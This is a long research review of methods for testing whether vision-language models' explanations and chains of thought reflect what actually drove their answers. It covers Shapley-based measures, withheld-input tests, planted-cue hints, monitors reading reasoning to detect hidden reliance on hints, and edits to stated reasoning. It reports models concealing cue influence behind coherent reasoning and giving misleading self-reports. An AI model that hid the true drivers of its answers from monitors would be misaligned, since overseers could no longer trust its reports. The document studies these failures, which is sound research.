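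A text share of 90% does not mean that a model nearly ignores the photo, because some dominance of text is built into the task. Without the question, the model can't know what to answer, and the prompts for multiple-choice tasks also contain the options and format instructions. Other work suggests that the task doesn't fully explain the dominance of text. *When Language Overrules* (2025) measured how much attention a model's internal layers gave to each kind of input. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMMU-Pro, text dominated most on the questions where the image mattered most for accuracy. Attention is a disputed measure of importance, and Parcalabescu and Frank avoid it for that reason, but the result agrees with theirs. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), which takes a similar Shapley-based approach to questions about videos, also notes that most earlier studies of VLMs had found a preference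 for language.

The image's larger role in explanations is harder to interpret. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model that barely needed the image to make a decision would rely on it to explain that decision. The explanation may be an invented justification, or the two outputs may require different information. A model can produce "Yes" from a rough representation of the scene, but it needs details from the image to write "steam" instead of "foam". Measuring the contributions of image and text when the same model describes the photo would show how much of the shift comes from writing about a picture.

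The averaging may also contribute. In a long explanation, an input token can raise the probability of one output word and lower that of another, so its effects can average near zero. This kind of cancellation can't happen with a one-token answer. Parcalabescu and Frank rule out explanation length as a cause because they matched the number of patches to the number of text tokens, but that controls only for input length.

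They also conclude that most of these VLMs are less self-consistent than text-only models. The evidence comes mainly from VALSE, a benchmark in which the model has to tell a correct caption from one with an altered phrase. The three LLaVA-based models averaged between −0.04 and −0.06 on post-hoc CC-SHAP there, and mPLUG-Owl3 averaged 0.12. In the earlier study, Parcalabescu and Frank found scores from 0.01 to 0.18 for text-only chat models on e-SNLI. But the versions of Llama 2 and Mistral without chat training scored between −0.08 and −0.11, lower than any of the VLMs on VALSE, and three of the four VLMs did quite well on VQA. The conclusion therefore holds for only some comparisons, and the VLMs and text-only models were never tested on the same tasks. mPLUG-Owl3, the newest of the four VLMs, had the highest scores, so the results may not be a good guide to the models of 2026.

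### Cost, access and the missing reader

CC-SHAP runs the model many times for each example. On an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics card, Parcalabescu and Frank needed about 7 minutes per example, or about 25 minutes with the LLaVA-NeXT models, which process each image at five resolutions. At 25 minutes each, 100 examples take almost 42 hours. Tests that edit the input took about 1.5 minutes per example, or about 7 minutes with the LLaVA-NeXT models.

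Like the correlational counterfactual test, CC-SHAP needs the model's output probabilities. Even when a company releases them, the tester has to pay for each of the repeated runs.

In return, the tester needs no reference explanation, image editor or LLM judge. The scores are also fairly stable. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the measurement on text-only models, the wording of the explanations varied from run to run, but the inputs' contributions hardly changed.

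CC-SHAP compares which inputs a model relies on for its answer and for its explanation. Because it doesn't use a judge, it also doesn't check what the explanation claims about those inputs. Suppose a model relies on the patch with the steam for both its answer and its explanation, but writes "There is no steam, so the drink must be hot." Its CC-SHAP score could still be close to 1.

### Withholding an input and then supplying it

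Javadov and colleagues first ask a VLM to say how its answer depends on each of two inputs, then run it with those inputs and compare the results with its claim. Some tests cover evidence the model has already used, and others cover evidence it has not yet received.

Suppose a model is asked whether a café drink is hot, and it may receive a receipt, a photo of the cup, or both. In the retrospective test, it receives both and answers "No". It also states that it would have answered "Yes" from the receipt alone and "No" from the photo alone, which implies that it relied on the photo. The tester then runs the model on each input separately. If it answers "Yes" both times, it actually needed both inputs to reach "No".

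The same rule turns claims and behaviour into a verdict:

δ = {m ∈ {A, B} : yₘ = y_AB}

Here yₘ is the answer from input m alone and y_AB is the answer from both. The set δ can contain only A, only B, both inputs (either alone would have been enough) or neither (the answer required the combination). Javadov and colleagues calculate δ once from the model's predictions of its own answers and once from its actual answers.

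In the prospective test, the model receives only the receipt, which lists one coffee. It answers "Yes", states what it would answer if it also had the photo, and chooses between two statements, that the receipt is sufficient to settle the answer or that it is insufficient. The tester then supplies both inputs. For each case there are two quantities:

Predicted change: ĉ = 1 if ŷ_AB ≠ y_A, otherwise 0

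Executed change: c = 1 if y_AB ≠ y_A, otherwise 0

y_A is the answer from the receipt alone, ŷ_AB is the answer the model says it would give with both inputs, and y_AB is the one it then gives. Averaging over all cases gives the two rates and their gap:

Gap = average of c − average of ĉ

If the model predicts that its answer will stay "Yes" when it sees the photo, but the photo shows ice cubes and the answer becomes "No", then ĉ is 0 and c is 1. Suppose the café tries ten orders, and the model predicts a change for one but changes its answer for six. The predicted rate is 10%, the executed rate is 60%, and the gap is 50 percentage points.

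Suppose the model also called two of the ten receipts insufficient, and its answer changed both times. Its precision is 2/2, or 100%, because both warnings were justified. Its recall is 2/6, or 33%, because it gave a warning for only two of the six answers that changed. Javadov and colleagues call the other four silent sufficiency failures, in which the model acts on incomplete evidence without warning. Recall is useful alongside the gap because the gap compares only totals. A model that predicted six changes but picked some of the wrong orders would still have a gap of zero.

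### How far the predictions fell short

The study covers ten VLMs. Eight are open-weight models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 2 to 35 billion parameters, and the others are GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models worked on four tasks:

- naming the genres of a film from its plot summary and poster (mm-IMDb, 300 films);
- deciding whether a mathematical function is even, odd or neither from its formula and its graph (IsoBench parity, 384 problems);
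- finding the maximum flow through a network from a table of numbers and a drawing (IsoBench max-flow, 128 problems);
- answering driving questions from six camera views, split into two sets of three (GoldenView, 55 questions).

The last task withholds some of the images, so it doesn't compare image with text. Ten models, four tasks and two choices of which input to withhold make 80 settings, and the table gives the median of each task's 20 settings. The median gap doesn't have to equal the difference between the two medians beside it.

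| Task | Predicted change | Executed change | Gap (points) | Recall of "insufficient" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mm-IMDb | 9.6% | 70.1% | 58.1 | 13.9% |
| IsoBench parity | 0.0% | 7.4% | 6.3 | 0.0% |
| IsoBench max-flow | 0.0% | 34.4% | 34.4 | 0.0% |
| GoldenView | 1.8% | 28.7% | 23.6 | 58.6% |

Executed change exceeded predicted change in 78 of the 80 settings, and no answers changed in the other two. Models seldom called their evidence insufficient, doing so for 11.6% of inputs in the median mm-IMDb setting. When they did, they were usually right, with a median precision of 77.6% on mm-IMDb and 100% on GoldenView.

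In the IsoBench tasks, the table and the drawing of a network contain the same information, so a model that says the table would add nothing to the drawing is mathematically correct. But the table can still change how well the model answers. Accuracy on max-flow was typically about 32 points higher with the table than with the drawing, and for one model, adding the withheld text changed 82% of its answers. A developer who trusted the model's statement would wrongly conclude that the model needed only the drawing.

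In the retrospective test, the models' self-reports again overstated how often one input was enough. On mm-IMDb, they implied that both the summary and the poster were needed for 14.3% of the items, but the models' behaviour showed this for 38.0%. On max-flow, they presented the two forms as interchangeable for 88.3% of the problems, but either form alone led to the same answer as both together for only 54.6%.

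GoldenView is a partial exception to this pattern. It records which camera view supports each answer, so Javadov and colleagues could compare the models' accounts with that record. When a model's account credited one set of cameras, that set contained the recorded view in 97.3% of cases. When the model's behaviour pointed to one set, that set contained it in 86.9%. But the behaviour often pointed to neither set in particular, because the model gave the same answer from either half of the cameras. The accounts may therefore describe where the relevant evidence is better than what the answer depended on, which would make them plausible but not faithful. With 55 multiple-choice questions, some of the answers that matched across the two halves could also be guesses.

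### How much the prompt and the scoring matter

The largest figure in the study, 70.1%, partly reflects a strict scoring rule. Film genres come as a list, and adding or dropping a single genre counts as a change. Javadov and colleagues rescored the eight open-weight models with looser rules based on the Jaccard index, which is the number of genres two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. When they counted lists with an index of at least 0.75 as unchanged, median executed change fell from 72.1% to 62.9%. At a threshold of 0.5, which they consider too lenient, it fell to 22.1% and predicted change fell to 0.4%. The models still underestimated the effect, but by 21 points instead of about 60.

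The genre lists were unstable even when the evidence stayed the same. The models received one prompt that asked only for an answer and another that also asked for the self-report. On mm-IMDb, switching between the two changed the answer for a median of 59.8% of single-input cases. Javadov and colleagues therefore recalculated executed change with the answer-only prompt throughout, and the median was still 60.6%, so the difference between the prompts did not create the gap. But the new evidence may not have caused the changes, because a model that revises its list so easily might do so after any change to its input. The researchers acknowledge this and count both kinds of change, since the model had committed to a particular answer either way. Supplying a blank poster, or one from another film, would help to separate the two. This concern is smaller for max-flow, where switching prompts changed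 17.4% of single-input answers.

The wording of the prompt also affects how much change a model predicts. The standard prompt included an instruction to repeat the answer if the missing input would add nothing, and described this as the expected result. In a check with two of the larger open-weight models, removing that sentence raised median predicted change on mm-IMDb from 10.3% to 32.0%, while executed change was 68.8%. Across four alternative wordings and all four tasks, executed change was higher than predicted change in 52 of 64 comparisons, equal in eight, and lower in four, by at most 6.9 points. There is therefore strong evidence that models underestimate the change, but the size of the underestimate depends partly on the prompt.

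Letting a model reason first made little difference to the gap. Javadov and colleagues could test this properly only on the two smallest Gemma models, where the median gap changed by 0.2 points. Reasoning did make those models flag posters as insufficient more often. The smaller one flagged 56.7% of posters, up from 5.9%, and nearly all of these flags were justified.

Asking for a self-report lowered task performance by a median of 3.6 points, and by 18.4 points on max-flow problems with both forms present. The results therefore describe a model that has been asked for a self-report, which may behave slightly differently from one that only answers.

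### Claims about missing medical tests

Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, applies the same idea to a claim that could affect a patient's care. A doctor who reads an automated prognosis may want to know whether another test would change it. Kamalov used complete records from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and trained a model to predict who would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Kamalov then hid every combination of four expensive inputs: the results of MRI scans, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid tests and a genetic test.

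A separate language model turned each prediction into a report for a doctor. If the report claimed that a missing test would change the assessment, Kamalov restored that test's results and checked whether

|p(with the test) − p(without it)| ≥ 0.10

where p is the predicted probability of dementia. A claim that the test would not change the assessment was correct if the difference was below 0.10. The four report writers were three Qwen2.5 models and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Together they wrote 51,200 reports, all of them about the same 40 of the 307 patients. Their claims about missing tests were correct this often:

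| Instructions to the writer | Qwen2.5 models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 38.7% | 16.8% |
| Prose, with the missing tests named | 26.8% | 6.3% |
| Fixed template | 40.5% | 81.5% |
| Template, with claims checked and returned for correction | 69.4% | 99.9% |

The prose results come from only 149 to 334 claims each, compared with more than 2,000 for each template result. In the last row, a program checked every claim against the restored data and sent the wrong ones back with the reason. The 99.9% therefore measures how well Claude Sonnet 5.5 corrected its reports when told about errors. The Qwen models did not do well even with this feedback. Across all conditions, restoring a test made a large enough difference to count as a change in only 26% of the cases the Qwen models commented on, so a writer that always claimed "would not change" would have been right about 74%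 of the time.

The published counts imply that the Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both mostly overrated the missing tests, although the Qwen models did so far more often. By those counts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly said about 460 times that a test would matter and about 90 times that it would not. Kamalov also concludes that the Qwen models overrated the missing tests, but says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 erred in the opposite direction, overstating how sufficient the available data were, as the VLMs had done.

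This is the reverse of what Javadov and colleagues found, but their VLMs described their own answers. The writers in Kamalov's study described another model, and the summary they worked from contained nothing about how it would respond to new data. They therefore had to guess, and suggesting a further test to a doctor may seem the safer guess. This makes the study better evidence for the method of checking than for any general tendency in self-explanations. Kamalov recommends either restoring the data first and writing the claim from the result, or leaving such claims out. With a real patient, the result of a missing test is unknown, so restoring the data means running the model on hypothetical values.

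The study also shows that Shapley values can give credit to missing inputs. The writers received a Shapley value for every input, including the missing ones, because the prediction model needed something in their place. Across five ways of filling the gaps, 12% to 23% of the total credit went to tests that the patient had supposedly never had. The share also depended on the baseline. When Kamalov filled the gaps with average values and used the prediction for an average patient as the baseline, missing tests got no credit because they were identical to the baseline. With a sample of real patients as the baseline, the same method gave them 17.8%. MM-SHAP involves a similar choice. Parcalabescu and Frank hide a patch by making it black, but a model can also interpret a black square, and blurring the patch or filling it with the surrounding colours could lead to different shares.

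### What each approach can detect

The model that answers "Yes" to every cup and cites steam has a low CC-SHAP score if the steam influences only its explanation. A test that withholds the whole photo would miss this problem. The answer does depend on the photo, because the photo contains the cup, so a model that says "I needed the photo" passes even though it is wrong about which part of the photo mattered.

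If a model's explanation claims that the receipt was sufficient when the photo would have changed the answer, however, the prospective test detects this directly. CC-SHAP can't, because it compares contributions without evaluating what the claim means and includes only the inputs that the model received. MM-SHAP also includes only those inputs, so it could measure the contribution shares of the words on the receipt but not the effect of an absent photo.

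Neither approach handles a model's prior knowledge well. Javadov and colleagues found that one Qwen model reached 93% of its usual score on film genres from the title alone. In such cases, the summary and the poster may each seem sufficient because the model recognises the film. A Shapley calculation includes knowledge that the model applies without any input in the starting value (0.50 in the cup example), so it attributes that knowledge to neither the image nor the text.

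Claims about a whole input are much easier to test than claims about a detail. To test "I needed the photo", a tester just leaves out the photo. To test a claim about a detail such as steam, the tester has to decide where the steam ends and edit the image, which may leave a smudge or half-erased object that misleads the model. Prompts without a photo are also normal for a VLM, unlike photos covered in black squares. Because the model outputs the answer it would give without the input, a program can compare that with its actual answer, without an LLM judge or access to probabilities. This allowed Javadov and colleagues to include two commercial models.

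The test's simplicity limits which questions a tester can ask, because each input has to make sense without the other. This is true of a plot summary and a poster but not of most questions about photographs. For example, "Is the drink hot?" has no sensible answer without the photo, and the photo alone contains no question. The model's statements are also replies to a detailed questionnaire, so they show whether it can describe its reliance on an input when asked. An explanation written for an ordinary user may never mention that reliance.

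## Planting cues and altering the stated reasoning

A tester can also use a planted cue to identify one influence on a model's answer without asking the model about it. The tester adds something that should not matter, such as a remark that the answer is "No", keeps the cases in which it changes the model's answer, and checks whether the explanations mention it. The inserted words in Atanasova and colleagues' tests work in a similar way but, unlike a planted cue, they can change the correct answer.

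Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the test for text-only models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their cues included a suggested answer and a set of worked examples in which the correct option always came first. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models gave other reasons in their chains of thought.

### Counting the admissions

Suppose a tester shows a vision-language model 200 photos of steaming cups and asks whether each drink is hot. The model answers "Yes" for 180. The tester asks about those 180 again and adds, "A barista told me the answer is no." Now 40 answers change to "No", and 10 of those 40 explanations give the barista's remark as a reason.

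Admission rate = explanations that give the cue as a reason / answers that the cue changed = 10 / 40 = 25%

The other 140 explanations don't count, because the remark had no visible effect on those answers.

Some of the 40 answers might have changed without the remark, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. If 8 would have changed anyway, the remark caused about 32 changes, and the rate is closer to 10/32, or 31%. The tester therefore has to show that the cue has an effect before counting admissions.

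### Cues in the question and cues in the picture

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied the test to 12 VLMs. They used 100 questions that ask which of two objects, one outlined in red and one in blue, is closer to the camera. Each cue in the text had a rough counterpart in the image:

| Type of cue | In the text | In the image |
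|---|---|---|
| Hint | "According to me, the answer is (A)" | A hint written on the picture |
| Marking | Asterisks around one option | A thicker outline around one object |
| Position | The order of the two options | Which object is on the left |

Every question came in two versions, one with the cue favouring the correct answer and one with it favouring the wrong answer. To test whether a cue had influenced a model, they calculated

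χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

where a is the number of questions the model got right only when the cue favoured the correct answer, and b is the number it got right only when the cue favoured the wrong one. A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If a is 30 and b is 10, for example, χ² is 400/40 = 10, so the cue passes. If they are 12 and 8, it is only 0.8. The researchers analysed only the cues that passed for a given model.

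GPT-4.1 then sorted the chains of thought into those that relied on the cue, those that mentioned it but set it aside, and those that never mentioned it. Only the first group counted as faithful.

Four of the models (QVQ-72B, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5) had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. They acknowledged the cues far more often than the other eight models, six of which had ordinary instruction training and two of which had learned from written examples of reasoning. Those eight almost never acknowledged a cue, however strongly it affected them.

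The reinforcement-trained models mentioned hints in the text most often. They mentioned asterisks and hints in the image less often, and hardly ever mentioned the thickness of an outline or an object's position. Some of these rates may be too low, because OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, and the researchers had to prompt Gemini to write its reasoning into its final answer.

They also studied two datasets in which the cue is already part of the photo. In Waterbirds, a model classifies a bird as a water bird or a land bird, and the background is sometimes misleading. In CelebA, it classifies a celebrity as blond or not blond, and most of the blond celebrities are women. The table groups the published rates by type of training.

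| Training | Models | Admitted using the background (Waterbirds) | Average | Admitted using gender (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 6 | 41–88% | 71% | 0% |
| Examples of reasoning | 2 | 83–94% | 89% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 70–88% | 82% | 0–1% |

Models that almost never mentioned a planted cue regularly cited the image background, so the kind of cue mattered more here than the training. Balasubramanian and colleagues hypothesize that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable, as with a lake behind a bird but not with a person's gender.

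The contrast may partly reflect the size of the effects. A misleading background lowered accuracy by 7 to 64 percentage points, while the unhelpful combinations of gender and hair colour lowered it by at most 10. These datasets also have no matched pairs of photos, so nobody can tell which answers the cue changed. For many of the CelebA answers, there may have been no influence of gender for the explanation to mention.

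### Reasoning that contradicts its own answer

Some chains of thought didn't mention the cue but still showed that something was wrong, because the reasoning contradicted the answer. In one, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, and that the door was nearer, but then concluded that the refrigerator was "indeed closer to the camera". Balasubramanian and colleagues call such reasoning inconsistent. In the cup example, inconsistent reasoning would read, "Steam is rising from the cup, and steam comes off hot liquids, so the answer is no."

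Inconsistent reasoning was more common when the cue favoured the wrong answer. Many of the inconsistent chains from reinforcement-trained models mentioned a text cue, whereas those from instruction-tuned models more often left it out. A reader can spot such a contradiction without knowing what the cue was, so it could serve as a warning sign. But image cues produced fewer contradictions and were also mentioned least often. The researchers have not yet shown that the warning sign works outside their experiments.

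### Whether a reader can tell what the model relied on

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tested a reader who does not know about the cue. They used mathematics problems in which the image contains everything, including the question, and put a misleading hint in the text prompt, so any influence from the text had to come from the hint. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, another attributed it to the user, and a third claimed that the model had obtained it by bribing a staff member.

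They sampled ten responses with the hint and ten without it, using only problems that the model usually solved unaided. The effect of the hint is

TE = P(hinted answer | hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint)

If a model gives the hinted answer in six of ten responses with the hint and one of ten without it, TE is 0.5. The professor's hint had a larger effect than the user's.

A second VLM, the monitor, then read the reasoning under two sets of instructions. The first set mentioned that there might be a hint, and the monitor had to judge whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. The second set did not mention hints, and the monitor had to judge whether the model had relied mainly on text or on the image. The score combined how often the monitor detected real influence with how often it correctly found none. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one scores 0.25.

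For two instruction-tuned models, the monitor did better when it looked for reliance on text, because their short reasoning often conflicted with the image. For two reasoning-trained models, it did better when it was told about the hint. These models mentioned the hint more often, but they also worked it into long, coherent arguments that a monitor not told about the hint tended to accept as visual reasoning. A model that mentions hints more often isn't necessarily easier to monitor in ordinary use, where nobody knows which cues to look for. A stronger monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, got similar scores in a smaller check.

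### Altering a chain of thought

The planted-cue test checks whether the reasoning leaves something out. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the stated reasoning affects the answer. They altered the chains of thought of text-only models in four ways and checked whether the answers changed.

Take the chain "Steam is rising from the cup. Steam comes off hot liquids", followed by the answer "Yes".

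| Alteration | Cup example | What an unchanged answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Keep only the first sentence | The model did not need the rest |
| Insert a mistake | Write "No steam is rising from the cup" and let the model continue | The model does not depend on that step |
| Replace it with filler | Write a row of dots of similar length | The content of the reasoning did not matter |
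| Paraphrase it | Write "Vapour is coming off the mug" | The model does not depend on the exact wording |

In the first three tests, an unchanged answer counts as evidence that the model's answer didn't depend on its stated reasoning. In the paraphrasing test, an unchanged answer is reassuring because it suggests that the meaning of the reasoning matters and the wording holds no hidden information. Lanham and colleagues found that how much models depended on their reasoning varied greatly between tasks, and that larger models often depended on it less.

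But a model can ignore its written reasoning and still describe its reasons correctly. Suppose a VLM recognises the steam, settles on "Yes" before writing anything, and then writes the sentence about steam. Deleting the sentence doesn't change the answer, because the model can still see the steam in the photo. The test therefore classes the reasoning as unfaithful, even though the steam did produce the answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues make the general objection that a hidden factor may cause both the reasoning and the answer. They add that altered reasoning is unlike anything the model would normally write, so the model's response to it may be unusual too.

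Even when a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning, that reasoning may not be a true account of why the model gave the answer. The barista's remark might lead the model to write "The cup looks cold" and then answer "No" because of that sentence. Inserting a mistake there would confirm that the sentence affects the answer, but the reasoning would still leave out the remark.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues cut short the reasoning of 18 VLMs. On mathematics problems with diagrams, reasoning-trained models became more accurate as they received more of their own reasoning, while instruction-tuned models changed little. On easier science questions, most models were accurate with very little of their reasoning. The models often favoured their final answer before the first reasoning step or within the first few steps. So for easy questions about pictures, the result of cutting the reasoning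 short may mainly reflect how easy the question is.

### Putting false statements into a VLM's reasoning

Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, developed the inserted-mistake test for VLMs. They placed one sentence at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue with the image still available. The sentence either stated something false, such as the wrong colour for a cap, or made a neutral promise to examine the image carefully. The neutral sentence shows how much of the effect comes from inserting any sentence, whether or not it is false.

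They tested ten open-weight models on 3,000 questions about everyday photos, charts and mathematics problems shown as images. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly both with no added sentence and with a true sentence added. The figures are averages over the ten models.

| | Photos | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after the neutral sentence | 94.3% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
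| Correct after the false sentence | 49.8% | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Gave the answer that the false sentence implied | 46.0% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

Even on photo questions that a model had answered with a probability above 0.99, it recovered from the false sentence only 47.5% of the time, so uncertainty about the picture does not explain the result. Recovery ranged from 16.2% for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 84.0% for Gemma-4-26B. When the researchers replaced the photo with a written description containing the same fact, average recovery rose from 50% to 86%, so models check a claim much more reliably against text than against an image.

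Lanham and colleagues' logic implies that a model that follows the false sentence depends on its reasoning, a good sign for faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues count the same behaviour as a failure to check. Both readings are sound, but they concern different qualities. A user would want the model to notice the mistake, correct it in writing and then give the right answer. A tester therefore has to read the new reasoning as well as the new answer.

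Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five models that other teams had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. On five sets of spatial questions, they put a misleading caption before the question or started the reasoning with a misleading line. An LLM judge then checked whether the reasoning matched the answer. The researchers call this match "faithfulness", though not in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Two other judges repeated the check, and all three agreed on 89% to 94% of cases.

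Both kinds of misleading text lowered accuracy considerably, and adding a doubt such as "but I could be wrong" restored part of it. When the models answered correctly despite the misleading text, their reasoning often still supported the wrong answer. The models that best resisted the misleading text were also the ones whose reasoning and answers disagreed most, even on unaltered questions. They stayed more accurate by ignoring bad reasoning, which also made their reasoning a poor indicator of their answers.

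In another condition, the researchers replaced the reasoning with an uninformative remark, much like the filler test. Accuracy rose in 12 of 25 combinations of model and dataset, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one, with changes ranging from −2.3 to +6.2 percentage points. However, the models became less certain in every combination for which the researchers report certainty, so the reasoning had an effect that accuracy alone does not show.

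Four commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were less easily misled than the open models, and their reasoning matched their answers more often. The comparison is not quite fair for the misleading reasoning, because the researchers could write directly into the open models' reasoning but could only instruct the commercial models to begin with the misleading line.

Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested it at intervals. Accuracy rose with training, but agreement between reasoning and answers generally fell. They preserved this agreement by rewarding the model only when its reasoning supported a correct answer. When they combined this reward with training examples that contained helpful and misleading text, the model learned to follow the helpful text instead of judging whether the text was right. The variation between repeated runs was sometimes larger than the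 effect of the training data.

### When a model writes that it is checking the image

A chain of thought can also contain claims about what the model is doing, such as "let me check the figure again". In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such claims are true, using 800 pairs of similar images that have different correct answers. After a model reasoned about the first image, the researchers added a sentence saying that the model would look again, swapped in the second image and let the model continue. A model that really looked again should have noticed the difference.

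Accuracy fell for all 15 models tested. Two sizes of Qwen3-VL were also tested with the user asking for another look in a new message.

| Model | Second image on its own | Swap after "let me check" | Swap after the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| 8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| 235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| 235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

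The "Thinking" versions, which have extra training in reasoning, lost more accuracy than the "Instruct" versions. The models could clearly use the second image, since most of the accuracy returned when the user asked. The added sentence did not cause the loss either, since the largest Thinking model's accuracy was 35.3% when the researchers swapped the image at a point where the model had written such a sentence itself.

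The test is good evidence against taking "let me check the figure again" literally. Shi and colleagues found that the models' attention to the image rose only slightly after such a sentence. Doubling the image's weight in the smaller Thinking model's attention raised its accuracy after the swap from 36.6% to 54.8%. In normal use, the image does not change halfway through an answer, and a model that relies on its earlier description will usually be right.

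### Changing the order or reversing the question

Liang, Rippe and colleagues, in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision–Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, leave the content of the explanation alone and change its place. A model answers each question twice, once with the answer first and once with the explanation first. The score is the share of questions on which the two answers match:

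Consistency = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[answer-firstᵢ = explanation-firstᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise. On easier A-OKVQA questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave matching answers 91.5% of the time and LLaVA-1.5-7B 82.2%. On e-SNLI-VE items where the photo contradicts the sentence, Qwen's answers matched only 58.1% of the time. Fine-tuning on explanations in both orders raised this rate to 93.5%.

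A model that uses its written reasoning can be expected to answer differently when the reasoning comes first, although Liang and colleagues argue that the order should hardly matter if explanations reflect the model's reasoning. On those contradiction items, Qwen's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 79.2 with the explanation first and 52.1 with the answer first. The low consistency may therefore mean that the explanation helped the model answer.

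High consistency can also be meaningless. In one task, LLaVA had to match a caption to the second of two images. Its answers were consistent in 98.7% of cases, but it was right only 0.8% of the time in either order because it nearly always chose the first image. Fine-tuning did not always make the explanations coherent. In one example, the fine-tuned LLaVA correctly answered that some airport vehicles were for air traffic, then explained that they were passenger shuttles.

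SPD-Faith Bench, from Lv and colleagues, uses opposite questions instead. A model sees 2,000 pairs of images with one difference each and is asked separately whether the two images are the same and whether they are different. It contradicts itself if it answers "Yes" to both. GPT-4o did so on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones, and Claude 4.5 Haiku on 16.5% and 37.5%. InternVL2.5-8B's rate fell from 32.5% on the easy pairs to 12.5% on the hard ones, but only because it called 98.4% of the hard pairs the same. A low contradiction rate can therefore mean that a model missed the differences.

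Another 1,000 pairs contain two to five differences. The model first estimates how many there are and then describes them. GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% for its estimates, but only 58.3% of its descriptions matched a real difference. Lv and colleagues call this pattern "seeing but lying", which is too strong. The estimate score gives partial credit for near misses, and based on the published mix of pairs, always guessing "three" would earn between 69% and 77%. Eight of the 12 models scored below that. The follow-up question also presents the model's estimate as fact, which pushes a model that guessed too high to invent differences. The descriptions are therefore evidence about visual grounding, not about whether the model concealed what it saw.

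### When there is no cue to find

A planted-cue test covers only the cues that the tester thought of. The model that answers "Yes" whenever it sees a cup could ignore the barista's remark every time, and its explanations about steam would still pass the test. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) covers more cues with a library of 288 visual symbols, including some with no obvious connection to the task, but no library can include every accidental pattern in a model's training data.

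The test also needs a cue that influences the model's answers. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tried a hint written as a line from a debugging file. When they put it in the text prompt, it shifted most models towards the hinted answer in fewer than 10% of cases, too few for a reliable score. The same hint had enough effect when they put it in the image.

This problem is likely to grow as models improve. In Balasubramanian and colleagues' study, the reinforcement-trained models admitted more cues but were less affected by them, so their admission rates come from fewer cases. Suppose a better model changes only 2 of its 180 answers after the barista's remark and admits the influence once. Its admission rate is 50%, twice that of the earlier model, but changing one explanation would move the rate to 0% or 100%. If no answers change, the rate is 0/0 and the test provides no information about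 the model's explanations. The tester can try a stronger cue, but one strong enough to change the model's answers may be so blatant that almost any explanation would mention it.

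## Predicting the model's answers from its explanation

A planted cue is informative only while it can still change a model's answers. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem, and they avoid it by measuring simulatability. An observer predicts the model's answers with and without the explanation, and the score is the difference in accuracy:

Simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

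The observer can be a person, an LLM or a small model trained for the task. Javadov and colleagues used the VLM itself as the observer in their tests with withheld inputs. The results depend heavily on whether the observer predicts the answer that came with the explanation or the answer to a new question.

### Recovering the answer that came with the explanation

Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, used a small language model, DistilBERT, as the observer. DistilBERT read the question and the VLM's explanation, but not the image or the answer, and chose the answer from a list of all possible answers. In their example, the question is "what animal is this?", the explanation is "it has a long neck and black spots", and DistilBERT chooses "giraffe". They repeated the test with human explanations to estimate the best achievable score.

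| Dataset | VLM's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 77.8% | 86.4% |
| e-SNLI-VE | 73.4% | 93.1% |
| ACT-X | 48.1% | 65.1% |

These figures lack a baseline, because Sammani and colleagues do not report how often DistilBERT was right when given only the question. They point out that VLMs learn to answer "yellow" whenever a question asks for the colour of a banana. DistilBERT could learn the same association, so part of the 77.8% may not depend on the explanations.

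An explanation can also score well by stating the answer. "The drink is hot" lets any observer recover the answer "Yes", but it gives no reason. The same problem occurs in real explanations. *WeNLEX* used explanations that a program had extracted from radiologists' reports, and removed the roughly 15% that contained no evidence its labelling tool could recognise. One of these, "Findings most consistent with moderate pulmonary edema", only repeats the diagnosis.

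In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) dealt with both problems for text-only models. They trained a language model, T5, to predict another model's answers from the input, the explanation or both. To handle the missing baseline, they subtracted T5's accuracy with the input alone from its accuracy with both. To handle stated answers, they first labelled an explanation as leaking if T5 could predict the answer from it alone.

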